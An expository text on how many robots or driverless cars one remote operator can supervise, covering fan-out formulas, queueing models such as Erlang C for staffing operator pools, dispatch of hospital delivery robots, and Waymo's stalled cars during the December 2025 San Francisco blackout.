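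Crandall and colleagues then tested whether such measurements could predict how a team would perform. They measured 13 people guiding robots by single instructions or by pointing them to a region to explore. From the results they predicted how long teams of three robots, in every combination of the two methods, would take to collect nine goals. Another 24 people did the task. The predictions ranked the teams in almost the right order, and in simple mazes the predicted times were close to the actual ones. In complex mazes, teams that relied on single instructions finished faster than predicted. Their operators had stationed the robots in different areas and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. The formula assumes that every machine has its own job, so it doesn't account for the time a person can save by letting one machine cover for another.

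### Racing robots through a maze

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), found that neglect times measured in advance were too long. They had placed simulated robots at random in a maze and timed how long each kept making progress toward a goal. Videotapes showed that people stepped in sooner, either because they saw a dead end ahead or because they did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, AT, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is

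fan-out = AT ÷ IT

This gives the same result as the older formula if the robot keeps working while the operator attends to it, because AT is then NT + IT. If the robot stands still during the interaction, AT equals NT and the result is one lower. In the earlier example, the operator still has eleven machines, but only ten are working at any moment.

To test the formula, the researchers gave people 18 simulated robots and asked them to find ten targets in a maze that stayed dark until a robot had explored it. A simple robot stopped at any obstacle, a bouncing robot tried to get around it, and a planning robot looked for a route through the area it could sense. Some early volunteers had collected their pay without trying hard, so the researchers ran races between groups of eight people, with cash prizes. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots working at once. The final column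 below shows activity time divided by fan-out. This ratio should stay constant because the controls were the same for every robot.

| Obstacles | Robot | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% of the maze | Simple | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| 35% of the maze | Bouncing | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| 35% of the maze | Planning | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| 22% of the maze | Simple | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
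| 22% of the maze | Bouncing | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% of the maze | Planning | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

The last column varied little, and Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference between the robots. They took this as support for the formula, but part of the agreement follows from arithmetic alone. If an operator sends a command every 3 seconds and each command keeps a robot busy for 15 seconds, five robots will be busy on average, whatever the operator is thinking. Activity time divided by fan-out is therefore the average gap between commands. The experiment did show that this gap hardly changed with the type of robot, which a designer needs to know to predict the benefit of a smarter one.

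The gap did change with the display. When the maze did not fit on the display and people had to scroll, interaction effort rose by 25 to 46 percent, and fan-out for planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97. A poor display can therefore reduce the benefit of better robots.

Another set of races varied the robots' speed. Bouncing robots had a fan-out of 4.44 at the slowest speed and 1.62 at five times that speed, because a fast robot reaches the next obstacle sooner. But multiplying speed by the number of working robots suggests that the fast robots together covered nearly twice as much ground. A company could therefore improve its reported fan-out by slowing its machines, even though they would get less done.

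### What the operator expects of the machine

An operator decides when to return to a machine by estimating how long it can work unaided. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time does not distinguish this estimate from the machine's actual ability. Their model separates the two: the time a robot can work unaided sets the potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

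Operators get less work from their machines if they either underestimate or overestimate how long each can work alone. Using the earlier numbers, suppose each of eleven machines can work alone for ten minutes and then needs a minute of help. If the operator believes the limit is five minutes and returns to each machine after that time, there is time for only six of them. If the operator believes the limit is twenty minutes, each machine works for ten, stands idle for ten, and then gets a minute of help. Even counting that minute as work, only about six of the eleven are working at any moment.

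*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game for measuring the two quantities separately. The player sends robots to fetch keys and open a series of locks before time runs out. When instructing a robot, the player also estimates how long it will work alone, and a timer counts down from that estimate. The game records the time spent with each robot and the number of robots active each second. In the first version, robots travel in straight lines without obstacles, so the researchers can calculate exactly how long each could have continued. A later version adds walls, traffic and longer lists of tasks.

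In the study by Perkins and colleagues, the two most common older formulas predicted a higher fan-out than people achieved, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a new test environment with more uncertainty. The improvement is plausible because the new model uses information about the operator that the older formulas lack. To use the model, a company must find out what its operators expect of each machine. The game gets this information by asking the player at every interaction and by preventing the player from watching the robots continuously, which few control rooms would do.

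*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the approach to operators who command several machines at once. Giving one instruction to a group of ten takes much less time than giving ten separate instructions, so fan-out can rise well beyond the limits given by the older formulas. However, the operator is less able to observe and direct each machine.

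### One person serving several robot arms

The same arithmetic applies when machines hand over part of every job on purpose. *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, HITL-TAMP, built to collect examples for training robot arms. To make coffee, planning software directs the arm to pick up a pod and carry it to the coffee machine. A person then takes control through a smartphone to insert the pod and close the lid, because contact between objects is hard for the software to model. Robots that reach such a step join a queue, and the person serves them one at a time while the software moves the others.

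Mandlekar and colleagues report how many time steps each task took and how many of those were under human control. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rough estimate of fan-out, the number of machines one person can attend to, if every step takes the same time and the software needs no extra time to plan.

| Task | Total steps | Steps under human control | Implied fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
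| Placing a nut on a peg, simulated | 582 | 20 | 29 |
| Assembling three pieces, simulated | 898 | 71 | 13 |
| Making coffee, simulated | 472 | 72 | 6.6 |
| Making coffee, real arm | 495 | 295 | 1.7 |
| Hanging a tool, simulated | 1,298 | 141 | 9.2 |
| Hanging a tool, real arm | 1,145 | 249 | 4.6 |

The simulated and real coffee tasks took a similar number of steps, but the person's part was four times as long on the real arm. A company that planned its staffing from the simulation would expect one person to serve six robots, but that person could not give two real robots all the help they needed.

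In one study, 15 people each used HITL-TAMP and an ordinary remote-control system for ten minutes per task. They averaged 28.7 coffee demonstrations with HITL-TAMP and 11.2 with the ordinary system. They rated the mental demand of HITL-TAMP at 36 out of 100, compared with 74 for ordinary control, even though they were serving several robots with HITL-TAMP. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the queue from the benefit of having the software do the easy parts.

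Switching between robots appears to have used up some of the time that HITL-TAMP could have saved. When the nut and peg could start anywhere on the table, HITL-TAMP cut the steps under human control from 168 to 24 per demonstration. If the operator's time had fallen in proportion, the time for 200 demonstrations would have dropped from 48 minutes to about 7, but it dropped only to 14. Waiting for a robot to become ready and getting used to the new scene probably account for much of the difference.

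### Unequal machines, random timing and safe numbers

A single fan-out figure assumes identical machines. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues propose checking that each machine's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve all the others. Suppose three machines can work alone for ten minutes and a fourth for only two, and each needs one minute of help. The average neglect time is eight minutes, which gives a fan-out of 9, but even these four machines fail the check, because serving the other three takes three minutes and the fourth can work alone for only two. The check is somewhat too strict, since the operator could return to the fourth machine between visits to the others. Machines of different kinds also take longer to serve because, as Olsen and Goodrich note, the operator must recall what each kind can do as well as what each machine was doing.

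Switching takes time even between identical machines. In the experiments by Crandall and colleagues, a robot's performance took a while to recover after the operator returned. If an operator needs 20 seconds to understand each new scene in addition to the minute spent helping, fan-out in the original example falls from 11 to 8.5. Needless requests for help also reduce fan-out. Acosta Calderon, Zhou and colleagues (2010) point out that the traditional model assumes no false alarms, and test an extended version that counts them. If every genuine request came with one false alarm that took half a minute to dismiss, fan-out would fall from 11 to about 7.7.

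Random timing also matters, because several machines can need help at once. The figures in the table are for neglect times that average 10 minutes and interaction times that average 1 minute, both varying randomly according to the exponential distribution, which is standard in simple queueing models.

| Machines | Average wait for the operator | Machines working alone | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|
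| 5 | 0.5 minutes | 4.4 | 44% |
| 8 | 1.1 minutes | 6.6 | 66% |
| 11 | 2.1 minutes | 8.4 | 84% |
| 12 | 2.6 minutes | 8.8 | 88% |
| 15 | 4.6 minutes | 9.6 | 96% |

If requests arrived at perfectly regular intervals, none of the eleven machines would ever wait and ten would always be working. When requests arrive at random, some come together and at other times no machine needs help, so machines have to queue even though the operator is idle 16 percent of the time. The table also shows that waiting time depends on the number of machines, so a company that measures waits with four drones and puts them into Cummings and Mitchell's formula will be using the wrong waits for a fleet of ten.

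Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concludes that the basic fan-out is a lower bound on the largest team a person can manage in practice, whereas Cummings and Mitchell treat it as too high. The table suggests how both can be right. A twelfth machine adds to the total work done by using some of the operator's idle time, but it also makes every other machine wait longer. A company interested only in output can therefore go beyond eleven, while one that needs prompt answers should stop well short of that. In Mau's simulations, choosing which robot to help next by how soon it could return to working alone reduced idle time, so the order of service also affects how large a team is worthwhile.

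A safe number of machines has to leave the operator some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. On the assumptions in the table, that limit allows eight machines. Many measured fan-outs come from short sessions, and Olsen and Wood measured theirs with people racing for prize money, so these figures are a poor guide to a full shift. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* also suggest that operators working in teams may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

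The number of machines one operator can supervise depends above all on what a machine can safely do while it waits for help. One operator might supervise eleven hospital robots, which can usually wait. With five machines, about a third of requests would arrive while the operator was busy with another. Even with two, about 9% of requests would have to wait, which is too many if a machine becomes dangerous the moment it needs help.

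## How staffing grows with the fleet

When several operators share a fleet, a request waits only if all of them are busy. In the earlier example, requests waited 1.1 minutes on average when one operator served eight machines. If ten operators share eighty such machines, still eight per operator, the average wait falls to about four seconds. The benefit of sharing is large for a small pool but shrinks as the fleet grows. A company that expects each operator to serve ever more machines just because the fleet is bigger will run short of staff.

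### Offered load

The offered load is the average number of operators who would be busy if the company never ran short of them:

offered load = machines × request rate × handling time

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 machines, each machine asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds to answer. The fleet sends 6,000 requests an hour, which take 180,000 seconds to answer. That is 50 hours of work every hour, so the offered load is 50.

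The handling time has to include everything that keeps an operator from taking the next request. Shi and colleagues argue that operators sometimes have to keep watching after they answer. If this raised the average handling time from 30 seconds to two minutes, the load would be 200.

A company with a load of 50 needs more than 50 operators. Fifty could keep up only by working every second of the hour, but requests arrive unevenly, so operators are sometimes idle. An operator with nothing to do at 9:00 cannot use that time to handle a rush at 9:10, so the queue keeps growing.

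### What Erlang C gives

Agner Krarup Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company, solved this problem for telephone exchanges in 1917. Call centres still use the formula, now known as Erlang C. For a load of a and a staff of n operators, it gives the share of requests that have to wait:

share that waits = T ÷ (S + T)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

T = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

The terms of S are the relative chances of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 requests in progress, when at least one operator is free. T covers all the cases in which every operator is busy. The average wait, counting requests that do not wait at all, is then

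average wait = share that waits × handling time ÷ (n − a)

The table applies both formulas to the hypothetical fleet.

| Operators | Machines per operator | Time operators are busy | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 59 | 98% | 84% | 25 seconds | 60% |
| 52 | 58 | 96% | 70% | 10 seconds | 36% |
| 55 | 55 | 91% | 38% | 2.3 seconds | 7% |
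| 58 | 52 | 86% | 19% | 0.7 seconds | 1.4% |
| 60 | 50 | 83% | 12% | 0.4 seconds | 0.4% |
| 65 | 46 | 77% | 3% | 0.05 seconds | 0.02% |

The first few operators above the load make the most difference. Going from 55 operators to 58 cuts the machines' total waiting by about 2.6 hours every hour, so it pays if an hour of a machine's delay costs slightly more than an hour of an operator's time. Going from 60 to 65 saves only half an hour, so those five operators are worth hiring only if a machine's delay costs about ten times as much as an operator's time. That may be true of a car in a freeway lane but is unlikely to be true of a robot in a corridor.

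Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow the exponential distribution, and that any operator can take any request. It also assumes that every request stays in the queue until someone answers it, but Waymo's cars often resolve a request themselves before an operator answers, which makes the real queue shorter than the formula predicts. When a power cut stops hundreds of cars at once, their requests are no longer independent, and the real queue is far longer than predicted.

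### The square-root rule

A simpler rule gives nearly the same answer:

operators = load + b × √load

If operators were never short, the number busy at any moment would vary around the load with a standard deviation equal to the load's square root. The number b sets how many standard deviations of spare staff the company keeps, and with it the quality of service. Halfin and Whitt showed in 1981 that in a large system the share of requests that wait depends almost entirely on b:

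share that waits ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + b × Φ(b)/φ(b))

Here φ(b) is the height of the standard bell curve at b and Φ(b) is the area under it to the left of b. About half of requests wait if b is 0.5, 22 percent if b is 1, and 3 percent if b is 2.

For the hypothetical fleet, √50 is about 7.1, so with b = 1 the company needs 58 operators after rounding up, or one for every 52 machines. In the next table, b stays at 1 and only the fleet size changes.

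| Machines | Offered load | Operators | Machines per operator | Time operators are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 2 | 15 | 25% |
| 300 | 5 | 8 | 38 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 58 | 52 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 500 | 523 | 57 | 96% |
| 300,000 | 5,000 | 5,071 | 59 | 99% |

Growing the fleet from 30 machines to 300 more than doubles the number of machines each operator can serve, but growing it from 3,000 to 30,000 raises that number by only about 11 percent. The number stays below 60 in a fleet of any size, because each machine takes one minute of an operator's time per hour. The basic fan-out formula gives the same limit.

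Once a fleet has thousands of machines, pooling helps only a little, and the company can raise the ceiling on machines per operator only by making requests fewer or shorter. If each of the 3,000 machines sent one request an hour instead of two, the load would be 25 and the company would need 30 operators, or one for every 100 machines. A more cautious confidence threshold makes the machines send more requests, so the company needs more operators.

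Even the modest gain from pooling may not be fully achievable, because it comes from keeping operators busier. Cummings and Mitchell cited studies in which performance fell when people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With that limit, the fleet of 3,000 would need 72 operators and the fleet of 30,000 would need 715, or about 42 machines per operator in both cases. On these figures, the workload limit matters more than the queue for any fleet above about 330 machines. The studies were of people supervising vehicles, so the right limit for people who answer short questions could be higher or lower.

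Dividing the staff into specialist groups also loses some of the gain. If the 50 hours of work fall into five equal types and each operator is certified for only one, each group has 10 hours of work and needs 14 operators, so the company needs 70 operators instead of 58. Waymo certifies its operators by type of task, but an operator with several certifications can move to wherever the queue is longest.

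### Requests that arrive in batches

The square-root rule needs changing if one event creates several tasks at once. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, examined a form of remote help that works this way. A car that detects trouble ahead sends its current situation to the operations centre, where software simulates many ways it could unfold. A different operator says what the car should do in each scenario, and the car receives the answers before it reaches the trouble. The centre can also give the same scenario to several operators to guard against mistakes, so a single request might occupy a hundred operators for a minute.

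Batches make the number of busy operators swing more widely around the same average. If every batch has k tasks, the approximation that Daw and colleagues discuss can be written as

operators = load + b × √(load × (k + 1)/2)

With k = 1, this is the ordinary rule. The table uses b = 1 and 30 seconds per task.

| Batches an hour | Tasks per batch | Offered load | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 50 | 58 |
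| 600 | 10 | 50 | 67 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 100 | 124 |
| 600 | 20 | 100 | 133 |

The first two rows have the same amount of work, but the batches of ten require nine more operators. A company that counted only the tasks per hour and applied the ordinary rule would have too few operators. Starting from the second row, doubling the number of batches multiplies the staff by 1.85, while doubling their size multiplies it by 2. Separate requests partly even out because cars are usually busy at different times, but the tasks in a batch all arrive together. Daw and colleagues prove that for large batches the staff needed grows in exact proportion to batch size. They offer the square-root version only as a guide to intuition, because it can fail when batches are rare.

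Their calculation for New York taxis is an extreme case. They assumed one request per 5,205 miles, based on Cruise's 2018 reports to California, one minute per task, and no more than a 0.1 percent chance that all the operators would be busy. With 500 tasks per request, a fleet of 1,000 taxis would need up to about one operator per car. Yet if the evening shift lasts twelve hours, the same assumptions imply that only about 16 operators would be busy on average, while the rest waited in case a batch arrived.

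For very large fleets, the paper found remote help far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. Los Angeles drivers cover 2.1 times as many miles a year as Minneapolis drivers, but at the busiest hour the city would need only 1.8 times as many operators for batches of the same size. Pooling saves operators, but the absolute numbers depend on treating the companies' reports of "disengagements" as requests for help. Those reports count how often a test car left automated mode because of a failure or a safety concern. A car may need advice about something like a double-parked van far more often than once in 5,000 miles.

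No company in the Senate inquiry described sending one question to hundreds of people. Small batches of requests are more likely, for example when several cars reach the same unexpected closure together or when a company sends every question to two operators. If requests came in batches of five, the hypothetical fleet would need 63 operators instead of 58.

### Whom to help first

When several machines are waiting, an operator or a program has to decide which to help first. If all requests take about equally long, the order affects which machines wait longer but not the average wait. With 58 operators in the hypothetical fleet, requests that have to wait are answered in less than four seconds on average, so the order hardly matters. It matters when there is a backlog, or when one operator watches several machines and can help only one at a time.

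A standard scheduling rule divides the penalty for each minute of delay by the minutes of help a machine needs, and serves the machine with the highest result first. Suppose a car blocking a lane has a penalty of 6 per minute and needs five minutes of help, while a car at the curb has a penalty of 1 per minute and needs one minute. The results are 1.2 and 1, so the operator should help the blocking car first. The total penalty is then 36, compared with 37 in the other order. If the blocking car needed seven minutes, the operator should help the car at the curb first, even though the blocking car is more urgent.

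This rule looks only at machines that already need help. A robot that is still moving may be about to get stuck, and preventing that could be a better use of an operator's time. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a restless bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A player chooses which machines to play, and in the restless version the others keep changing while they are not being played. Here each robot is a machine, and playing it means giving it an operator.

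Finding the best choice for the whole fleet quickly becomes impractical as it grows, because each added robot multiplies the number of combined situations. The researchers instead compute a number called the Whittle index for each robot separately. If every moment of help carried a fee, the index would be the fee at which helping that robot was only just worthwhile. If three operators are free, they go to the three robots with the highest positive indexes. Adding a robot means calculating its indexes but leaves the others unchanged.

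Dahiya and colleagues tested this on simulated delivery robots crossing a city, each with some chance of getting stuck at every stage. With up to four robots and two operators, few enough to compute the best possible policy, the index performed within about 13 percent of that policy. With up to 25 robots, it did better than sending operators to stuck robots at random or using rules based on only the next step or two. For nine robots and three operators, planning two steps ahead took about a minute of computing per decision. Choosing by index took less than two millionths of a second, with the indexes computed in advance.

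The method requires knowing the chance that each robot will get stuck at each place, with and without help. The simulation supplied these probabilities, but a real company would have to estimate them. The index also does not exist for every problem, although it existed for at least 94 percent of the random cases the researchers checked.

If nobody knows those chances, a program can learn from operators' choices. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) had people manage four simulated robots, few enough to watch at once, and recorded which one they took over at each moment. The researchers trained a small neural network to score each robot, assuming that people are more likely to choose robots with higher scores. When a person then managed twelve robots, the program switched them to the one with the highest score.

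The program learned by comparing robots, because a robot that the operator ignored may still have needed help, just less than another robot did. A simpler program that sorted situations into "took over" and "did not take over" did not account for this. In tests with a simulated operator whose true preferences the researchers knew, the comparison method picked the right robot 79 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the simpler program.

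Twelve people then tried the system on a video-game course with hazards and a goal. The robots did significantly better when the program chose which one to control than when people chose for themselves. People also found the task easier when the program chose, rating it 4.5 out of 7 for ease instead of 2.9. In a pilot, only highlighting the suggested robot had confused people, so the program switched them to it automatically.

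A program that copies an operator's preferences would also copy any bad habits. Swamy and colleagues found that one person liked to take over near the goal and another near the health packs, depending on where their own robots tended to fail. The game described each robot with four numbers for its position, direction and health. A street scene contains far more information, and the researchers acknowledge that learning which robot to help could then be as hard as learning to do the operator's job.

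*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate how urgently each driverless car needs attention. The car sends a description of nearby lanes, detected objects and its planned path. At about 40 kilobytes, this is some 625 times smaller than the camera images. The model returns an urgency score from 0 to 10 and a short explanation to help the operator understand the scene when switching from another car. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger.

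The researchers tested FleetAgent on recorded drives, some of which they had paired with deliberately flawed plans. They counted a score as a failure if it was lower than the one people had approved, or more than two points higher. The general model FleetAgent was built on failed on 15.1 percent of cases when it received the same information as text. GPT-4o, the best of the other models tested, failed on 13.6 percent. FleetAgent failed on 12.1 percent, a modest improvement. The test involved no operators, so it cannot show whether they would make better decisions or reach the right car sooner with FleetAgent.

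Such a score could catch some errors that a car does not flag, because the cars send their plans whether or not they request help. For example, the model could flag a car that detects a row of cones and still plans to drive through them. But the description contains only what the car's own software has detected, so the model cannot catch the error if the software misses the cones. The model also took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, longer than a typical wait in a well-staffed pool, so it suits continuous monitoring better than sorting a short queue.

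### Hospital robots that ask busy staff

The staffing formulas assume a pool of operators with no other job. In hospitals, delivery robots often send requests for help to transporters, the employees who carry specimens, medicines and supplies, and whose workload the robots are meant to reduce. A larger fleet then sends more requests to the same number of transporters.

In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) ran a simulation in October with 33,079 transport requests recorded at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. Their controller gave a job to a robot only when no transporter was free and the robot seemed able to meet the deadline. As a result, robots were given jobs when everyone who could load or unload them was busy. With two robots, the share of late deliveries rose from 6.6 to 7.0 percent, and among urgent deliveries from 3.8 to 4.6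 percent. Four robots made both figures worse. The two robots also took up 56 minutes of staff time a day for every 100 beds.

In an updated version of the simulation, transporters had to walk to each pickup and the nearest one took the job. The robots still did not consistently improve results across a range of staffing levels, deadlines and types of delivery. The number of elevators mattered far more. In one scenario without robots, doubling the assumed elevator capacity cut late deliveries from 55 to 3 percent. The records did not include the hospital's real staffing, deadlines or elevator capacity, so the simulation cannot predict how well robots would work in Freiburg.

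In November 2026, the same researchers, Siwek and Świetlicka, examined the timing of requests more closely in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*. They compared several rules for dispatching two robots by the average minutes of lateness per delivery, counting each urgent delivery four times.

| Dispatch rule | Weighted lateness | Robot trips a day | Calls to staff a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry everything | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
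| Forecast that ignores the help robots need | 1.24 | 6.6 | 16.5 |
| Forecast that includes this help | 1.08 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Same forecast, but only if staff are free at both ends | 0.99 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The forecast that left out staff time predicted the greatest benefit from giving urgent specimens to robots when the transporters were busy, but the robots then waited for those same transporters to help them. Including this help in the forecast led to better choices. Even so, where transporters did at least some of the robot support, 46 percent of robot trips began when no transporter was free, compared with 18 percent if the system had sent robots at random on about the same number of trips. A rule designed to minimise lateness uses robots when the queue is long, which is when staff are least able to help them.

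The last rule in the table reverses the October controller's condition and sends a robot only when staff are free. It nearly halved the calls and reduced lateness, mostly by using the robots less. Having people carry everything still did slightly better on average, because of the scenarios in which staff were unavailable 80 percent of the time. When staff were available more often, Siwek and Świetlicka found no measurable difference between human transport and the forecast that included staff help.

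The robots were therefore least useful in the conditions that might lead a hospital to buy them. In a separate set of scenarios, the robots' disadvantage more than doubled when the number of transporters across the three daily shifts fell from 62 to 44. Adding robots or making them faster also increased the disadvantage.

The small saving per trip explains much of this. On the median route, a person needs about 7.5 minutes to carry a specimen and 1.8 to pick it up and hand it over. A robot trip spares the walk, but loading, coordination, unloading and cleaning take about 5.9 minutes of staff time, so the hospital saves less than three and a half minutes. An employee must also make at least one extra walk to meet the robot. When the researchers let robots leave their loads unattended in a receptacle at the destination, the disadvantage fell by about half.

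## What happens when many machines ask at once

The formulas for staffing a pool of operators assume that machines run into trouble separately. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo cars met dark traffic lights on the same afternoon and evening. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked for an explanation, and Waymo (2026) answered on January 30. The city responded two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also submitted on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

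### The San Francisco blackout

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. Waymo said the cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and operators took longer to answer. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. The table combines the two filings.

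| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic, and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
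| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call the hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of stranded cars peak |

Waymo has not explained why the surge came hours after the first signals failed. The sun had just set, so darkness and evening traffic may have contributed.

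Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops in the area that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, which means at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some may have come from congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine waits, such as at a crowded merge. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how many long stops in that area unanswered requests caused. It also counts stops, not cars. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority's summary of a March hearing, mentions "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", almost twice as many as were there.

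The 96 percent figure describes how the stops ended but not how long they lasted, so a car that blocked a lane for forty minutes before driving on counts the same as one that blocked it for two. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, which the company treats as confidential.

The city's records show that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stranded car delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA says this is an undercount because staff put their emergency work first, and it acknowledges that the effects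 of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The cars added to dispatchers' work when the emergency line was already taking about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

### Why the cars waited

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. In some cases, the software asked an operator to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and says it had worked well in smaller outages. Operators normally answered promptly, but during the blackout a car could stand in an intersection for many minutes waiting for an answer.

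Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. A fleet can therefore block streets even when its software handles most cases without a long wait.

Waymo gave Congress a different account. In a letter to Senator Markey, which his office published with Interiano's reply for Aurora, the company wrote that a waiting car "continues to make decisions independently". Less than three weeks earlier, it had told the California regulator that cars unsure about a dark signal "wait until their requests are addressed". The two statements are compatible, because a stationary car can still control its brakes, watch for hazards and keep deciding to stay where it is. But the letter describes an ordinary day, when many requests become unnecessary while the car waits. A dark signal usually stays dark until the power returns,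 so waiting gives the car little new information and its request stays in the queue.

Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), several outside experts had initially guessed that the cars had lost their cellular connection. Adding operators can shorten a queue of requests, but it cannot help a car that operators cannot reach.

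### A fivefold surge, step by step

Such a queue can grow quickly in the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 machines. Each machine normally asks for help twice an hour, each answer takes 30 seconds, and 58 operators keep the average wait below one second. Suppose a blackout raises the rate to ten requests per machine for each hour it is working, and each machine that asks must stop until it gets an answer.

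1. One operator can answer 120 requests an hour, so 58 operators can answer 58 × 120 = 6,960.
2. If all 3,000 machines kept working, they would send 30,000 requests an hour, more than four times what the operators can answer. The queue therefore grows.
3. A waiting machine sends no new requests. As more machines stop, fewer are left to ask, and the queue settles when those still working send 6,960 requests an hour. At ten requests each, that is 696 machines.
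4. The other 3,000 − 696 = 2,304 machines have stopped, which is 77 percent of the fleet. Operators are helping 58 of them, and 2,246 are waiting.
5. The operators clear 6,960 requests an hour, so a machine that joins the queue waits 2,246 ÷ 6,960 = 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes.

Erlang C, with its steady arrival rate, would have this queue grow for ever. The next table repeats the calculation for other surges.

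| Request rate compared with normal | Machines stopped | Share of the fleet | Wait for an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 680 | 23% | 5 minutes |
| 2 times | 1,260 | 42% | 10 minutes |
| 3 times | 1,840 | 61% | 15 minutes |
| 5 times | 2,304 | 77% | 19 minutes |
| 10 times | 2,652 | 88% | 22 minutes |

The first doubling of the load causes most of the harm. The 58 operators can handle only 16 percent more than the normal load, so any lasting increase above that leaves much of the fleet standing still.

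The queue also builds much faster than it clears. In a fivefold surge, a working machine asks for help after six minutes on average, and half the fleet has stopped about six minutes into the surge. If the request rate returned to normal after the queue had levelled off, the operators would need about 50 minutes to catch up because they have little spare capacity. A similar lag may partly explain why reports of stranded cars in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, though cars on their way to a depot also still had to cross intersections with dark traffic signals.

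When cities share a pool of operators, an emergency in one can delay machines in the others. Suppose the blackout affects only 800 of the 3,000 machines, the rest keep sending requests at the normal rate, and operators answer requests in the order they arrive. Each request then waits a little over seven minutes. About 450 machines are stopped in the blackout area and another 450 where the power is on. A company can prevent this by reserving some operators for the unaffected cities, but machines in the blackout then wait longer. Waymo has not said whether its passengers elsewhere noticed any delay that evening.

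The example is most useful for comparing remedies. It is not an estimate for San Francisco, where the cars' request rate is not public and many cars crossed dark traffic signals without a long wait.

### When a whole city needs help

A government could stop many more vehicles than a blackout does. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) considers a future version of the 2013 Boston lockdown, when officials asked residents to stay indoors during the search for a bombing suspect. If most vehicles drove themselves, the authorities could stop them by jamming their wireless connections, closing roads on digital maps or putting out traffic cones. Passengers in a vehicle without a steering wheel could not take over, so they would depend on remote operators, who might be unable to reach the vehicle or unwilling to help.

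Goodall had earlier used Erlang C to estimate that 19,072 operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The lockdown study compares that number with the roughly 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston at any moment. If each needed its own remote driver at the same time, Boston alone would need nearly eight times as many operators as Goodall estimated for the whole country.

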